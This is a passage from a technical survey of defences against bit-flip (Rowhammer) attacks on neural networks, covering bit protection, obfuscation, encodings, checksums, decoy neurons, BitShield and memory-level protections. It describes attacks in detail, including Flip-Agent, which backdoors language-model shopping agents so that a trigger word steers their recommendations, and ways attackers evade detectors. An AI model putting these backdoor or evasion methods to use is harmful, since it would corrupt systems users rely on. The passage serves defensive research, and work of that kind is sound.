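There is good reason to expect that guarding a short list of bits would work. According to *ObfusBFA*, vulnerable bits make up less than 0.01% of the total. Gradient searches also almost always pick the most significant bits of 8-bit weights, an observation that Abumandour and colleagues cite and that underlies RADAR, a checksum-based defence.

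The bits an attack chooses can also lie close together. The stealthy version of T-BFA redirects one class while trying to preserve the others. Rakin and colleagues found that it chose bits only in the last layer of both ResNet-20 and VGG-11. When the attack sent all images to one class, more than 90% of the flips were in the last layer. In ResNet-20, that layer has only 640 weights, about 0.24% of the network.

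### Moving the rows that hold vulnerable bits

DNN-Defender protects the listed bits by moving the memory rows that contain them. Copying a row also recharges it, so each move reverses the leakage Rowhammer has caused so far. An attacker who knows the row's new location can target it there but has to start the hammering over.

To move a row of weights, the memory controller picks another row at random and copies its contents to a reserve row. It then copies the weights into the random row, and the reserved contents into the row the weights came from. Each copy takes about 90 nanoseconds, because the data never leaves the memory chip. A fourth copy recharges a nearby row that holds less important data.

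DNN-Defender does not count accesses, so it has to keep moving every protected row in case someone is attacking it. It must make each move before an attacker could reach the Rowhammer threshold, the number of accesses that causes a bit flip. The threshold is about 4,800 in recent low-power memory, down from 139,000 in early DDR3. A lower threshold leaves time for fewer moves. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the defence can protect about 55,000 bits in separate rows at a threshold of 8,000, but only about 7,000 at a threshold of 1,000.

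In simulated attacks on a VGG-11, an adaptive attacker needed about six times as many additional flips to do the same damage when 8,000 bits were protected instead of 2,000. The earlier result that 24,000 protected bits were enough for this network comes from a test with only 100 flips beyond the protected bits. Larger networks had longer lists of bits to protect. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the longest lists had 151,000 bits for one network and 311,000 for the other.

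Zhou and colleagues describe 24,000 bits as about 4% of the VGG-11, but that would be true only of a network with 75,000 8-bit weights. The version for CIFAR-10 has roughly ten million, so the true share is about 0.03%. DNN-Defender is less selective than this figure suggests, because it moves whole rows of memory. A row typically holds 8 kibibytes, so the weights fill about 1,200 rows, with an average of 20 protected bits in each. Unless those bits cluster in a few layers, DNN-Defender has to keep moving most of the network.

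The defence leaves the model's accuracy unchanged and reserves almost no memory. Zhou and colleagues estimate that it adds about 0.02% to the chip area. However, it needs two new processor instructions, a modified memory controller and changes to the memory chips, so nobody can add it to an existing computer. The evidence comes from circuit and software simulations. Zhou and colleagues calculated, but did not test with an actual attack, that an attacker would need about 1,180 days to break the defence at a threshold of 4,000.

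### Hiding where the bits are

ObfusBFA needs no new hardware. It makes the positions of vulnerable bits unpredictable, so that an attacker cannot match them to weak memory cells in advance. It searches for vulnerable bits, then inserts a random number of dummy operations before the layers that contain them. These do not affect the model's output, but they shift the data that follows to new addresses. A flip meant for a vulnerable bit then hits some other bit, where it is usually harmless.

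The method also covers the code that runs the model. *ObfusBFA* reports a search for vulnerable points in OpenBLAS, a widely used mathematics library. The search reversed each of the library's 154,554 conditional jumps, the points where a program chooses between two paths. Only 85 of these changes lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50, and another 148 made the program crash or stall.

Other defences hide the positions of channels or bits. HammerDodger shuffles a network's channels, and RREC rotates the order of the bits inside the weights. If all eight rotations of an 8-bit weight are equally likely, a flip aimed at the top bit hits it only one time in eight.

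Such hiding works better the more exact bits the attacker needs. If each layer can shift independently to any of 16 positions, an attacker who needs one exact bit in each of ten layers would hit all ten by chance about once in 10¹² attempts, while one who needs only a single bit, as in the OneFlip backdoor, would succeed once in 16.

The researchers tested ObfusBFA against six attacks and report much lower attack success rates, no loss of clean accuracy, and little extra time or storage. The defence needs neither retraining nor the training data. The researchers assume that the attacker may know the method but cannot learn the random numbers the defender's program generates as it runs.

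### Redundant codes and locked weights

Another way to guard a weight is to store it in a code that takes many bit flips to change. In ordinary 4-bit storage, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so one flip turns 5 into −3. *DeepNcode* gives an example with 7-bit codes in which the same change takes seven flips. It assigns the codes so that the changes attackers favour need many flips.

In tests on ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 with several attacks, including T-BFA, the method multiplied the number of bit flips an attack needed by an average of 6.6 to 7.6 for 4-bit weights and 11.3 to 12.4 for 8-bit weights. The networks needed no retraining and kept their accuracy, but their storage grew by 50% to 125%. The method also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the program that decodes the weights.

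These multiples may understate the protection against Rowhammer. Seven flips in one code must hit seven particular adjacent bits, so one 4-kibibyte memory frame must have weak cells at all seven positions. If weak cells occur independently at the median rate of 33 flippable bits per million, the chance that a given frame has all seven is about 4 × 10⁻³². In practice, an attacker would look for other changes to the weight that take fewer flips.

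DeepNcode needs so much storage because it encodes every weight. Encoding only the most sensitive weights would need far less, but it would protect the model only if the defender had found all the weights that matter. The same condition applies to locking, which means putting the chosen weights where an attacker cannot flip their bits, for example in memory on the processor chip. Two groups tested this condition by assuming a perfect lock.

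### An untouchable last layer

Rakin and colleagues reran T-BFA assuming that the attacker could not flip any bit in the last layer, as if the defender had kept that layer in an enclave. All three versions of the attack still succeeded, each with fewer than 30 additional flips.

Rakin and colleagues call the improvement slight but do not give exact counts. The three versions of the attack needed only 3.6 to 5.2 flips on average against an undefended ResNet-20. If the attacks needed close to 30 additional flips, the total would be about seven to nine times as high, a larger relative gain than piecewise clustering gave against the same attacks. The total would still be around 30 flips, not far above the 24 that DeepHammer made in physical memory.

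Locking the last layer would stop attacks that flip bits only there, including OneFlip in its published form. An attacker who knows about the lock can flip bits in earlier layers instead. The last layer computes class scores from the features that earlier layers extract from the image, so if the flips make the features of a hen image resemble those of a goose, an intact last layer will label it a goose.

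### Blocking an attack's own choice of bits

A defender might do better with an exact list of the bits an attack will use. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this best case in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use outside tools, such as an online shop's search function. Wang also led the work on Aegis.

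Their attack, Flip-Agent, makes a shopping agent recommend a vendor the attacker has chosen when the customer's request contains a trigger word, such as "sneakers". The attacker knows all the weights and can flip up to 50 bits. The researchers tested the attack on six 8-bit models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The attack success rate, the share of requests with the trigger word that led to the chosen vendor, was between 92.6% and 99.2%. The altered agents gave the same answer as before to 90% to 100% of requests without the word.

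Wang and colleagues then assumed that the defender knew which bits Flip-Agent rated most critical and could make 50, 75 or 100 of them impossible to flip. The table gives the attack success rate in each case.

| Model | No defence | 50 bits blocked | 75 bits blocked | 100 bits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| AgentLM-7B | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 95.2% |
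| AgentLM-13B | 94.4% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 96.5% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92.6% | 92.0% | 91.2% | 90.5% |

Blocking 100 bits, twice as many as the attacker could flip, lowered the success rate by only 2.1 to 4.9 percentage points. A real defender would know less about the attack and would probably choose worse bits. When Wang and colleagues selected the flips simply by gradient size, the attack succeeded in only 5.6% to 29.6% of cases. A defender who chose bits the same way could therefore protect many irrelevant ones and miss many that Flip-Agent targets.

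However, 100 bits is a very short list for models of this size. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights has 64 billion bits, so protecting 0.03% of them, roughly the share DNN-Defender protected in VGG-11, would mean guarding about 19 million. The agent study shows that blocking the bits an attack would target first is not enough, but it does not show whether a much longer list would work. The study also tested the defence only against trigger words in the customer's request, and it does not report flipping bits in physical memory.

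### Why the next best bits are nearly as good

A layer with a million 8-bit weights has a million top bits, and flipping any one of them changes its weight by 128 quantization steps. The flips differ in effect only because the weights multiply different activations and later layers use the results differently. With so many similar flips available, protecting the hundred most damaging bits is unlikely to weaken the attack much.

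The way DNN-Defender builds its list supports this explanation. Each round of its search finds a set of bit flips that ruins the model, without reusing bits from earlier rounds. If each round took 43 to 113 flips, as Hector and colleagues found for a VGG-11, a list of 24,000 bits would contain about 210 to 560 such sets.

A defender could guard the top bit of every weight instead of ranking the weights. That would mean protecting an eighth of all the bits in an 8-bit model, and an attacker could still flip the next bit, which would change a weight by 64 steps, half as much as flipping the top bit.

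### Tensors that most defences leave out

A list of weight bits to guard also usually leaves out the small, high-precision tensors, such as biases. Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in six quantized image and speech classifiers. In each network, they found that a flip in the typical bias tensor changed the class scores far more than a flip in the typical 8-bit weight tensor, by a factor of 65 to 12,000 in average squared change.

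Damage from flips in high-precision tensors also spread further through the network. In ResNet18, a typical flip of this kind changed 54% of the activations by more than a tenth and lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points. A typical flip in the 8-bit weights changed 1% of the activations by that much and did not affect accuracy.

A bias is a constant that a network adds to a unit's sum. These classifiers store it as a 32-bit integer, so flipping one of its upper bits can change it by millions or billions of steps, compared with at most 128 for an 8-bit weight. In a convolutional layer, the network adds the same bias at every position of every image, so one flip can affect a whole channel.

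CoarseHammer exploits this weakness by flipping random bits within the high-precision tensors. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture, but needs no weights, data or gradients. In simulation, Abumandour and colleagues attacked the six classifiers and four language models. At least 89.8% of runs on each classifier reduced it to chance accuracy within 32 flips, and at least 81.5% of runs on each language model did so within 64. The median successful run took at most 24 flips. Spreading 64 random flips over all the parameters reduced the language models to chance accuracy in at most 12.5% of runs.

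The researchers also attacked nine of the models with Rowhammer on a desktop computer whose memory had built-in protection against it. They used 16 memory frames with known weak cells. The table also gives the average number of 4-kibibyte memory pages that held the targeted tensors.

| Model | Pages with targeted tensors | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
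| ResNet8 | 9 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| ResNet18 | 18.5 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50 | 50.4 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | 22.4 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% |
| DS-CNN | 10.5 | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 142 | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 289 | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 227 | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 259 | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25% |

Storing the weights in fewer bits did not help, because the high-precision tensors stayed the same. In simulations on Llama-3.2-3B with two lower-precision formats, the CoarseHammer attack succeeded in 96% of runs.

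According to Abumandour and colleagues, most defences for model parameters protect only the weights. These include binarization, weight reconstruction and one form of error correction built into the weights. The search that prepares DNN-Defender's list also ranks weight bits, so biases would probably not appear on it. Common software loads biases into ordinary memory with everything else, where Rowhammer can reach them, although some researchers have assumed that they stay on the processor chip.

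### Would guarding those tensors be enough?

Guarding the high-precision tensors should add little overhead. In the four language models, they make up less than 0.04% of the parameter bits, and the pages that hold them total about 0.6 to 1.2 megabytes. A defender could keep them in on-chip memory, if the processor has room. Alternatively, DNN-Defender could move them as it moves rows of weights. Even if each of the 289 pages that hold them in Gemma-2-2B were in a separate row, there would be far fewer rows than the 7,000 that the defence can protect at a threshold of 1,000. Storing the tensors in a code that more than doubled their size would add less than two megabytes.

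The list would also be easy to make and keep up to date. A defender can identify these tensors from their size and number format, without running a search, and fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) changes neither property. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so a list of vulnerable weight bits can go out of date. When Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned the six classifiers for 50 passes through the data, up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights changed. CoarseHammer, which flipped up to four bits before each pass, still reduced four of the classifiers to chance accuracy in every run.

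Abumandour and colleagues did not test a model with the high-precision tensors guarded, so the benefit must be estimated from their other results. With those tensors guarded, an attacker who does not know the weights would have to flip bits at random in the 8-bit tensors, which did almost no damage to five of the six classifiers. Language models might remain somewhat exposed. If high-precision tensors hold at most 0.04% of the bits, at most about 2.5% of runs with 64 random flips would hit one. Yet in one model 12.5% of such runs fell to chance accuracy, so most of those failures must have come from flips elsewhere.

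The scales of quantized weights may need guarding too, because each scale affects many weights. Flip-S, an earlier attack that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, changes these scales in vision transformers.

A white-box attacker could still target the ordinary weights. In the simulations by Abumandour and colleagues, the standard search brought four of the six classifiers to chance accuracy with 6 to 19 bit flips, and locking the biases would not protect the bits it flipped. Guarding the high-precision tensors could therefore stop an attacker who knows only the architecture, but stopping one who also knows the weights would require a defence for the rest of the model as well.

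## Can corrupted weights be detected and repaired while the model runs?

Guarding chosen bits works only if the defender has predicted which ones an attacker will flip. A defender can also check for flips while the model runs. Before deployment, the program computes a short summary of the weights and stores it. It later recomputes the summary, and if the two differ, the weights have been tampered with. The program can then replace the damaged weights if it has a clean copy.

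### Checksums for groups of weights

The simplest way to summarise a group of weights is to add them up. Suppose a program divides a million 8-bit weights into groups of 512 and stores a 2-bit signature for each group. The 1,954 signatures take up 489 bytes, about 0.05% of the memory the weights need.

The two signature bits are the bits worth 256 and 128 in the sum of the group's stored integers. Flipping a weight's top bit changes the sum by 128, which changes the signature but leaves the seven lowest bits of the sum unchanged. For example, if the sum is 300, the signature is 1 and 0. Flipping the top bit of a weight of 5 turns it into −123 and lowers the sum to 172, so the signature becomes 0 and 1.

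A second flip can hide the first by cancelling its effect on the sum. If the same group contains a weight of −20, flipping its top bit changes it to 108, which raises the sum by 128. The sum is 300 again, so the signature matches even though both weights are wrong by 128 steps.

A scheme can prevent this by adding some weights and subtracting others in a secret random pattern. If the program adds the 5 and subtracts the −20, the two flips lower the result by 256 and the signature changes. If it adds or subtracts both, the flips still cancel, so the attacker has an even chance of escaping detection. The program can also form groups from weights chosen at random from across the model. Two given weights then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing a group, so an attacker who does not know the groups can seldom find a pair that cancels.

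RADAR, a 2021 defence by Li, Rakin and colleagues, compares 2-bit checksums of the weights while the model runs. According to *DeepNcode*, RADAR's reported detection rate on ResNet-18 is 96.1%, with less than 1% extra computation and 5.6 kilobytes of extra memory, enough for about one checksum per 500 weights.

A mismatch shows which group is damaged but not which weight. The program can reload the whole group from a clean copy or, if it has none, set the group's weights to zero. Zeroing the group in the example would remove 0.05% of the weights, which is probably a smaller error than leaving one of them at an extreme value.

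HASHTAG, presented by Javaheripi and Koushanfar in the same year, stores hashes, which are short codes that almost any change to the data will alter, including two flips that cancel in a sum. *DeepNcode* reports that HASHTAG has a 100% detection rate on ResNet-18, with 0.01% extra computation and 1.8 kilobytes of memory. The overhead is small partly because HASHTAG covers only some of the model. Abumandour and colleagues say it hashes the layers that a gradient search would attack, so it misses flips in any other layer.

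### Decoys for the attacker's search

Those layers are difficult to predict. In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) attacked a ResNet-20 three times with different sample images, and no layer had a bit flipped in all three attacks. When they checked units at random instead, they had to monitor at least half of the network to detect more than 90% of attacks, which raised the time for one inference from 1.13 to 2.95 milliseconds.

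The NeuroPots defence draws the attack towards weights that the defender already monitors. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so weights that multiply large activations rank high in the attacker's search. NeuroPots multiplies the activations of a few randomly chosen units, called honey neurons, by about two and divides their outgoing weights by the same factor.

For example, doubling an activation of 0.5 and halving a weight of 0.05 leaves their product at 0.025. But if the layer's scale stays the same, flipping the weight's top bit now changes the next unit's sum by 1.28 instead of 0.64, so the search is likely to choose that weight. Rounding the smaller weights introduces some error, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points across six networks.

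The defender stores a checksum for each small block of these honey weights, plus a clean copy of the weights in protected memory such as an enclave. The program checks the blocks during inference and replaces any block whose checksum has changed. This increased inference time by 1.1% to 9.7% and storage by at most 1.3%.

Liu and colleagues attacked each of the six 8-bit image and speech networks 50 times with every method in the table. They counted a repair as successful if accuracy returned to within three percentage points of the clean model's. The last four attacks are adaptive versions of DeepHammer, in which the attacker knows how the defence works but not where the honey neurons are.

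| Attack | Detected | Successfully repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 100% | 90% |
| T-BFA | 100% | 90% |
| DeepHammer | 100% | 85% |
| Avoiding the weights with the largest gradients | 100% | 76% |
| Avoiding the most active units | 100% | 75% |
| Attacking only the most active units | 100% | 82% |
| Avoiding units that trial attacks hit repeatedly | 100% | 81% |

Detection is easier than repair because a single flip in a honey weight is enough to reveal the attack. But repair does not require finding every flip. In one attack on a VGG-16, 10 of the 13 flips hit honey weights, and restoring those weights raised accuracy from 10.7% to 90.3%. The remaining three flips did little by themselves because the search picks each flip to add to the damage from earlier ones.

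An attacker who knows where the honey neurons are can avoid them all, and NeuroPots then detects nothing. To make this attack harder, Liu and colleagues placed more honey neurons in the sensitive layers and reduced the activations of other vulnerable units. The attacker then needed up to 243 bit flips to ruin a ResNet-20 while avoiding the honey neurons, compared with 14 on the undefended network.

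Detectors may also miss bit flips in high-precision tensors, such as biases and normalization weights. Abumandour and colleagues argue that RADAR, HASHTAG and NeuroPots would all miss CoarseHammer, which targets these tensors, because the three defences monitor the weights or layers that gradient searches tend to select. They did not test the attack against any of the three.

### Codes that expose a flip

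An error-detecting code adds spare bits to every weight, so the check does not depend on where the attacker flips bits. The shortest code in *DeepNcode* stores a 4-bit weight in 7 bits. Only 16 of the 128 possible 7-bit patterns represent weights, and any two of these differ in at least three bits. Flipping one or two bits therefore always produces an invalid pattern, which the program can detect when it decodes the weight.

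In this code, for example, 5 is 0101110. Flipping the first bit gives 1101110, which stands for nothing.

To calculate the published gains in flips needed, the researchers recorded which weights each attack altered in an unprotected network, then worked out how many flips the same alterations would take in the code. This assumes that the attacker still wants the same changes, but an adaptive attacker could look for changes that take fewer flips. For example, the code represents 5 as 0101110 and −8 as 1111111, which differ in only three places. Turning 5 into −8 therefore takes three flips and does more damage than turning it into −3, which takes seven. The code guarantees only three flips per altered weight, less than half the average gain reported for it.

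Even flipping three specific bits in one weight is hard with Rowhammer. If weak cells occur independently, the chance that one gibibyte on the median memory module contains a suitable frame for a given weight is about 1 in 100 million.

For a 4-bit ResNet-20, decoding all the weights took 0.31 milliseconds and one inference took 0.83, so decoding at every inference would add about 37% to the inference time. *DeepNcode* suggests decoding once every 1,000 inferences, which here means a little more than once a second. It argues that this is frequent enough because the fastest attack in its comparison, at 0.31 flips per second, would need more than 11 seconds. But at that rate, the attack's 36 flips would take almost two minutes, so the paper understates its safety margin. It predicts a 100% detection rate from this timing argument but does not report a measured rate.

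The schedule also has a weakness, because the model must use decoded weights between decodings. If the program keeps them in ordinary memory, a single bit flip there does its usual damage until the next decoding overwrites it.

### A second model that checks the answers

DeepDyve, a 2020 defence, checks the main model's answers instead of its weights. It runs a smaller model beside the main one, which the defender has trained to give the same answers. When the answers differ, DeepDyve runs the main model again. This corrects a temporary fault, such as an error in one calculation, but does not repair a flipped weight.

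This is why, in the test by Abumandour and colleagues, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs after a CoarseHammer attack on both models but could not restore the right answers. With a checker half the size of the main model, agreement between the two fell from 84% of inputs to 1%.

DeepDyve assumes that its checker stays intact. Abumandour and colleagues reject this assumption because the checker runs beside the main model, and an attacker can find the sensitive tensors of both in the same way.

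The alarms could still be useful, because an operator who saw them rise from 9% to 96% of inputs could stop the service and reload both models. A backdoor would be harder to notice because it changes few answers.

DeepDyve also needs far more computation than a checksum. If a checker half the size of the main model needs half the computation, each input needs 1.5 times as much computation as before. Rerunning the main model on the 16% of inputs where the two disagree brings the total to about 1.66 times.

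### When to check and what to restore

A check every 1,000 inferences can let through up to 1,000 wrong answers. Rowhammer is slow, but this gives the defender limited extra time because much of the work comes before the first flip. In *BITSHIELD*, a 2025 paper on protecting compiled models, Chen, Yuan and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 17.5 hours to search 256 megabytes of memory for weak cells. The attacker searches their own memory, so the victim's weights stay intact and every check passes. An attack that needs only one flip, such as OneFlip, can then do all its damage between two checks.

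Repair also depends on where the clean copy is stored. A second copy in ordinary memory is exposed to the same attack. The model file on disk is safer, but operating systems keep recently used files in memory, and according to Abumandour and colleagues, DeepHammer and two later attacks flip bits in those cached pages. A program that reloads the model may therefore receive the corrupted page again unless it forces a new read from the disk.

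The weak memory cell also remains after a repair, so the attacker can flip the same bit again if the restored weight returns to the same place. Moving the weights to other memory would at least force the attacker to get them placed in weak cells again.

When a model continues to learn after deployment, each legitimate update changes its weights and makes the stored summary obsolete. The program therefore has to check the weights immediately before each update and compute a new summary immediately after it. Otherwise the new summary may include a bit flipped by an attacker, and later checks will not detect it.

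### The cost of checking every parameter

The detection results so far come from image and speech classifiers. A large language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights has about 15.6 million groups of 512 weights, so two-bit signatures for all of them would need roughly 3.9 megabytes of storage. A 32-bit hash for each group would need about 62.5 megabytes, less than 1% of the model's size. The hashes would miss random damage to a group about once in four billion cases, compared with once in four for the two-bit signatures.

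Reading the weights is the larger burden, because each check has to read all 8 gigabytes. A graphics processor that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second would need at least 4 milliseconds, so one check per second would use about 0.4% of its reading capacity, not counting the time to compute the hashes. But a check before every token would roughly double the reading for a model that serves one request at a time, because the model already reads nearly all its weights to produce each token.

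The high-precision tensors are small enough that a program could compare every bit with a clean copy in protected memory, which should reveal the flips that CoarseHammer makes.

### Flips in the program's code

Even a complete check of the weights misses an attack on the code that uses them. Developers often compile a model into a standalone program, which stores the weights separately from the machine instructions. A flipped bit in an instruction can make the program leave a layer early or repeat a loop the wrong number of times without changing any weight.

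Chen and colleagues flipped every code bit in 13 compiled image classifiers, one at a time. In each program, between 11,588 and 45,369 of these flips reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. These vulnerable bits made up 2.9% of the code bits on average, and about 80% of them made the model give most images the same label when flipped. Quantized models had about as many vulnerable bits as the smaller non-quantized programs, so storing the weights as integers gave little protection.

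Models that run in ordinary software frameworks share this weakness. Abumandour and colleagues describe FrameFlip, a 2024 attack on the mathematics library that such a framework uses.

An attacker can also tamper with the code that performs a check. Chen and colleagues show that one bit flip can make a program skip a checksum comparison, which most of the defences above assume cannot happen. Liu and colleagues place the detector out of the attacker's reach. *DeepNcode* assumes that the decoding program is in flash memory, which Rowhammer does not affect. That assumption is reasonable for many small devices, but servers and desktop computers load programs into DRAM. The stored signatures need protection as well, because an attacker could change a weight and its signature together so that they still match. RADAR therefore keeps some of its data in secure memory on the chip.

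### BitShield: a check that depends on its own code

BitShield, the defence by Chen and colleagues, adds two checks when a developer compiles the model. The first is a checksum of the code, which the program computes before each layer runs and compares with the value from compilation. If the two values differ, the program crashes on purpose. The checksum depends on the order of the bytes as well as their sum, so two opposite changes do not normally cancel out.

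An attacker might make the program skip these comparisons, so the second check looks for abnormal behaviour in the model itself. For each input, the program measures how far the model's answer is from a random guess, in which every class has the same probability. It then computes the gradient of that distance with respect to the last layer's weights and adds up the sizes of all its entries. The developer records the totals for the training data and sets two limits:

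lower limit = minimum − 0.3 × (average − minimum)

upper limit = maximum + 0.3 × (maximum − average)

If the totals range from 2 to 10 with an average of 5, the limits are 1.1 and 11.5. A total outside these limits raises an alarm, whether a damaged weight or a damaged instruction caused it.

The compiler protects this calculation by scrambling some of its numbers with the correct code checksum. At each inference, the program unscrambles them with the checksum of the current code. If a flip has changed the code, the numbers come out wrong and the total is likely to fall outside the limits. An attacker would have to change many separate instructions to prevent this. However, Chen and colleagues leave the final comparison with the limits to the user, whose own program also needs protection.

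The tests of BitShield covered ten compiled classifiers with 32-bit weights and used simulated memory modules based on measurements of real ones. The attackers knew exactly how the defence worked and tried to avoid it. An attack counted as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points without causing a crash or an alarm.

| Attack | Success without BitShield | Success with BitShield |
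|---|---|---|
| On code, largest possible damage | 100% | 0% |
| On code, smallest sufficient damage | 100% | 0% |
| On weights | 96.2% | 7.5% |
| Average | 98.75% | 2.49% |

The average mitigation rate of 97.51% therefore combines a rate of 100% against flips in code with 92.5% against flips in weights. Attacks on weights succeeded most often against a GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-10, at 24.8%. When attackers avoided up to 90% of the weight bits that most affected the second check, their average success rate across all the models rose to 15.3%.

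BitShield added an average of 2.47% to inference time and did not change the models' answers. Chen and colleagues tested two models for false alarms, and ordinary test images caused none. The largest overhead was 8.2%, for a ResNet50 with 1,000 classes, because the gradient calculation grows with the number of classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more at every step, so the same check could slow it down considerably.

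Chen and colleagues judged attacks by overall accuracy, and their results do not show whether BitShield would detect a backdoor that does not change the model's outputs on ordinary inputs. BitShield also protects only compiled programs. Abumandour and colleagues point out that this excludes the many models that run in frameworks such as PyTorch.

BitShield does not repair damage, so the operator has to reload the program after an alarm. An attacker who only wants to interrupt the service can still do so by flipping one bit, because BitShield responds to damaged code by crashing.

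## Can the memory itself keep bits from flipping?

Every model-specific defence leaves something unguarded, such as a bias tensor or the code that runs a check. Memory that resisted Rowhammer would protect all of a model's data and code, along with every other program on the machine. Manufacturers already build several Rowhammer protections into memory chips. Researchers have bypassed the most widely used ones, most recently on graphics cards used to run neural networks.

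### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few check bits with every word of data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two, but three flips can make it return the wrong data. For example, a small code can store a 4-bit weight in 8 bits so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. In this code, 5 is 01010101 and −3 is 11011000. The table shows what happens when an attacker flips bits in the stored 5.

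| Flips | Stored pattern | Differences from the code for 5 | Differences from the code for −3 | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11010101 | 1 | 3 | Restores 5 |
| 2 | 11011101 | 2 | 2 | Reports an error it cannot correct |
| 3 | 11011001 | 3 | 1 | "Corrects" the pattern to −3 |

In the last case, the program receives −3 without any warning.

Real memory uses longer words. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) assume from earlier analysis that NVIDIA's workstation cards store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, a 6.25% overhead. A 16-byte word holds sixteen 8-bit weights, so an attacker needs at least three flips within the same sixteen weights to change one silently. Longer codes detect some triple errors but not all.

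ECC is common in servers, but researchers defeated it on DDR3 memory in 2019 with an attack named ECCploit, and on DDR4 servers in 2025 with ECC.fail. Each DDR5 chip also has its own internal code, called on-die ECC. According to Lin and colleagues, two published attacks, including Phoenix, have flipped bits in DDR5 memory despite this code. On-die ECC also hides small errors from the rest of the computer, which makes an attack harder to spot.

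Stronger error-correcting codes exist, such as Chipkill, which IBM described for servers in 1997 and which can correct the errors from an entire failed memory chip. In a 2021 study of HBM2, a type of memory used on data-centre graphics cards, Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues proposed codes that cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the usual codes, without extra check bits. They designed these codes for the patterns that natural faults leave in memory. An attacker's flips could form different patterns, so the improvement may not apply to Rowhammer attacks.

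### Refreshing threatened rows

Refreshing a threatened row in time prevents a bit from flipping, whereas error-correcting code (ECC) repairs it afterwards. The simplest approach is to refresh all memory more often. GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, already refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, half the 64 milliseconds common in older computers, but attackers can still flip its bits.

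Since DDR4, memory chips have also had target row refresh, which looks for rows that programs access unusually often and recharges their neighbours. The chip does this without involving the processor, but it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly bypassed the defence by accessing more rows than the chip can track.

Refresh management, a newer feature, gives the chip more time for this work. The memory controller counts accesses to each section of the chip and pauses after a set number so that the chip can refresh threatened rows. The DDR5 and GDDR6 standards both include it. However, Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that processors with DDR5 memory controllers do not yet use it.

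### Counting every access

Per-row activation counting, an addition to the DDR5 standard, removes the limit on how many rows a chip can track. Each row stores its own counter, which increases with every access. When a counter reaches a threshold, the chip signals the memory controller to pause and then refreshes the neighbouring rows.

Suppose bits start to flip after 4,800 accesses to nearby rows and the limit is 1,000 accesses per row. An attacker can access the rows on both sides of a target, so the target faces about 2,000 accesses before a refresh, plus the few that arrive while the chip waits for the pause. Accessing many other rows does not hide an attacked row, because the chip does not rely on a list that could fill up.

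The protection depends on setting the limit low enough. Some cells flip after fewer accesses than the manufacturer measured, and the number needed can change over time. Keeping a row open for longer also reduces the number of accesses needed to flip a bit, an effect called RowPress that Luo and colleagues described in 2023. A limit that allows only for ordinary Rowhammer could be too high to stop RowPress.

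Per-row counting needs memory chips with counters and a controller that responds to their signals, so nobody can add it to an existing computer. Lin and colleagues recommend it for graphics cards too, but say that nobody has explored how much such defences would reduce the cards' speed and bandwidth or how much storage they would need.

### Keeping tenants' memory apart

Rowhammer mainly affects rows close to the one an attacker accesses, so a cloud provider can place each customer's data far from everyone else's. Siloz, which Loughlin and colleagues presented in 2023, gives each virtual machine its own physically separate blocks of rows. Citadel, a 2025 design by Saxena, Wang and Daglis, also changes how the system allocates memory. Both work mainly in software, so a provider could use them on current machines. They might also work on graphics cards if the manufacturer changed the driver.

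Software that separates customers by leaving memory rows unused between them has to know how the chip arranges its rows, which manufacturers seldom publish. On the graphics cards that Lin and colleagues tested, row numbers did not follow the physical order, and most flips appeared within 15 row numbers of the accessed row, so leaving one numbered row unused between two customers would not have separated them. *ColumnDisturb*, a 2025 study, also found disturbance that spreads along the memory's columns, which could weaken a separation based on the distance between rows.

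Separation also doesn't protect the model from hostile code inside a customer's own virtual machine, such as a malicious package in a training program, because that code shares the same part of the memory as the model.

| Protection | Where it is available | What wider use would need |
|---|---|---|
| ECC, one error corrected per word | Many servers and workstation graphics cards | Turning it on, where the card and provider allow it |
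| On-die ECC | DDR5, and newer graphics memory such as HBM3 and GDDR7 | New chips |
| Target row refresh | DDR4 and later | Nothing, but attackers have got past it |
| Refresh management | DDR5 and GDDR6 standards | Memory controllers that use it |
| Per-row activation counting | DDR5 standard | New chips and controllers |
| Separate memory for each tenant | Research systems | Changes to the hypervisor or graphics driver |

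### From a damaged model to control of the computer

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to show Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card. Their attack, GPUHammer, flipped bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. It produced only eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested, but a single flip was enough to reduce a neural network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The attacker was an ordinary user who shared the card with the victim, as customers of some cloud services do.

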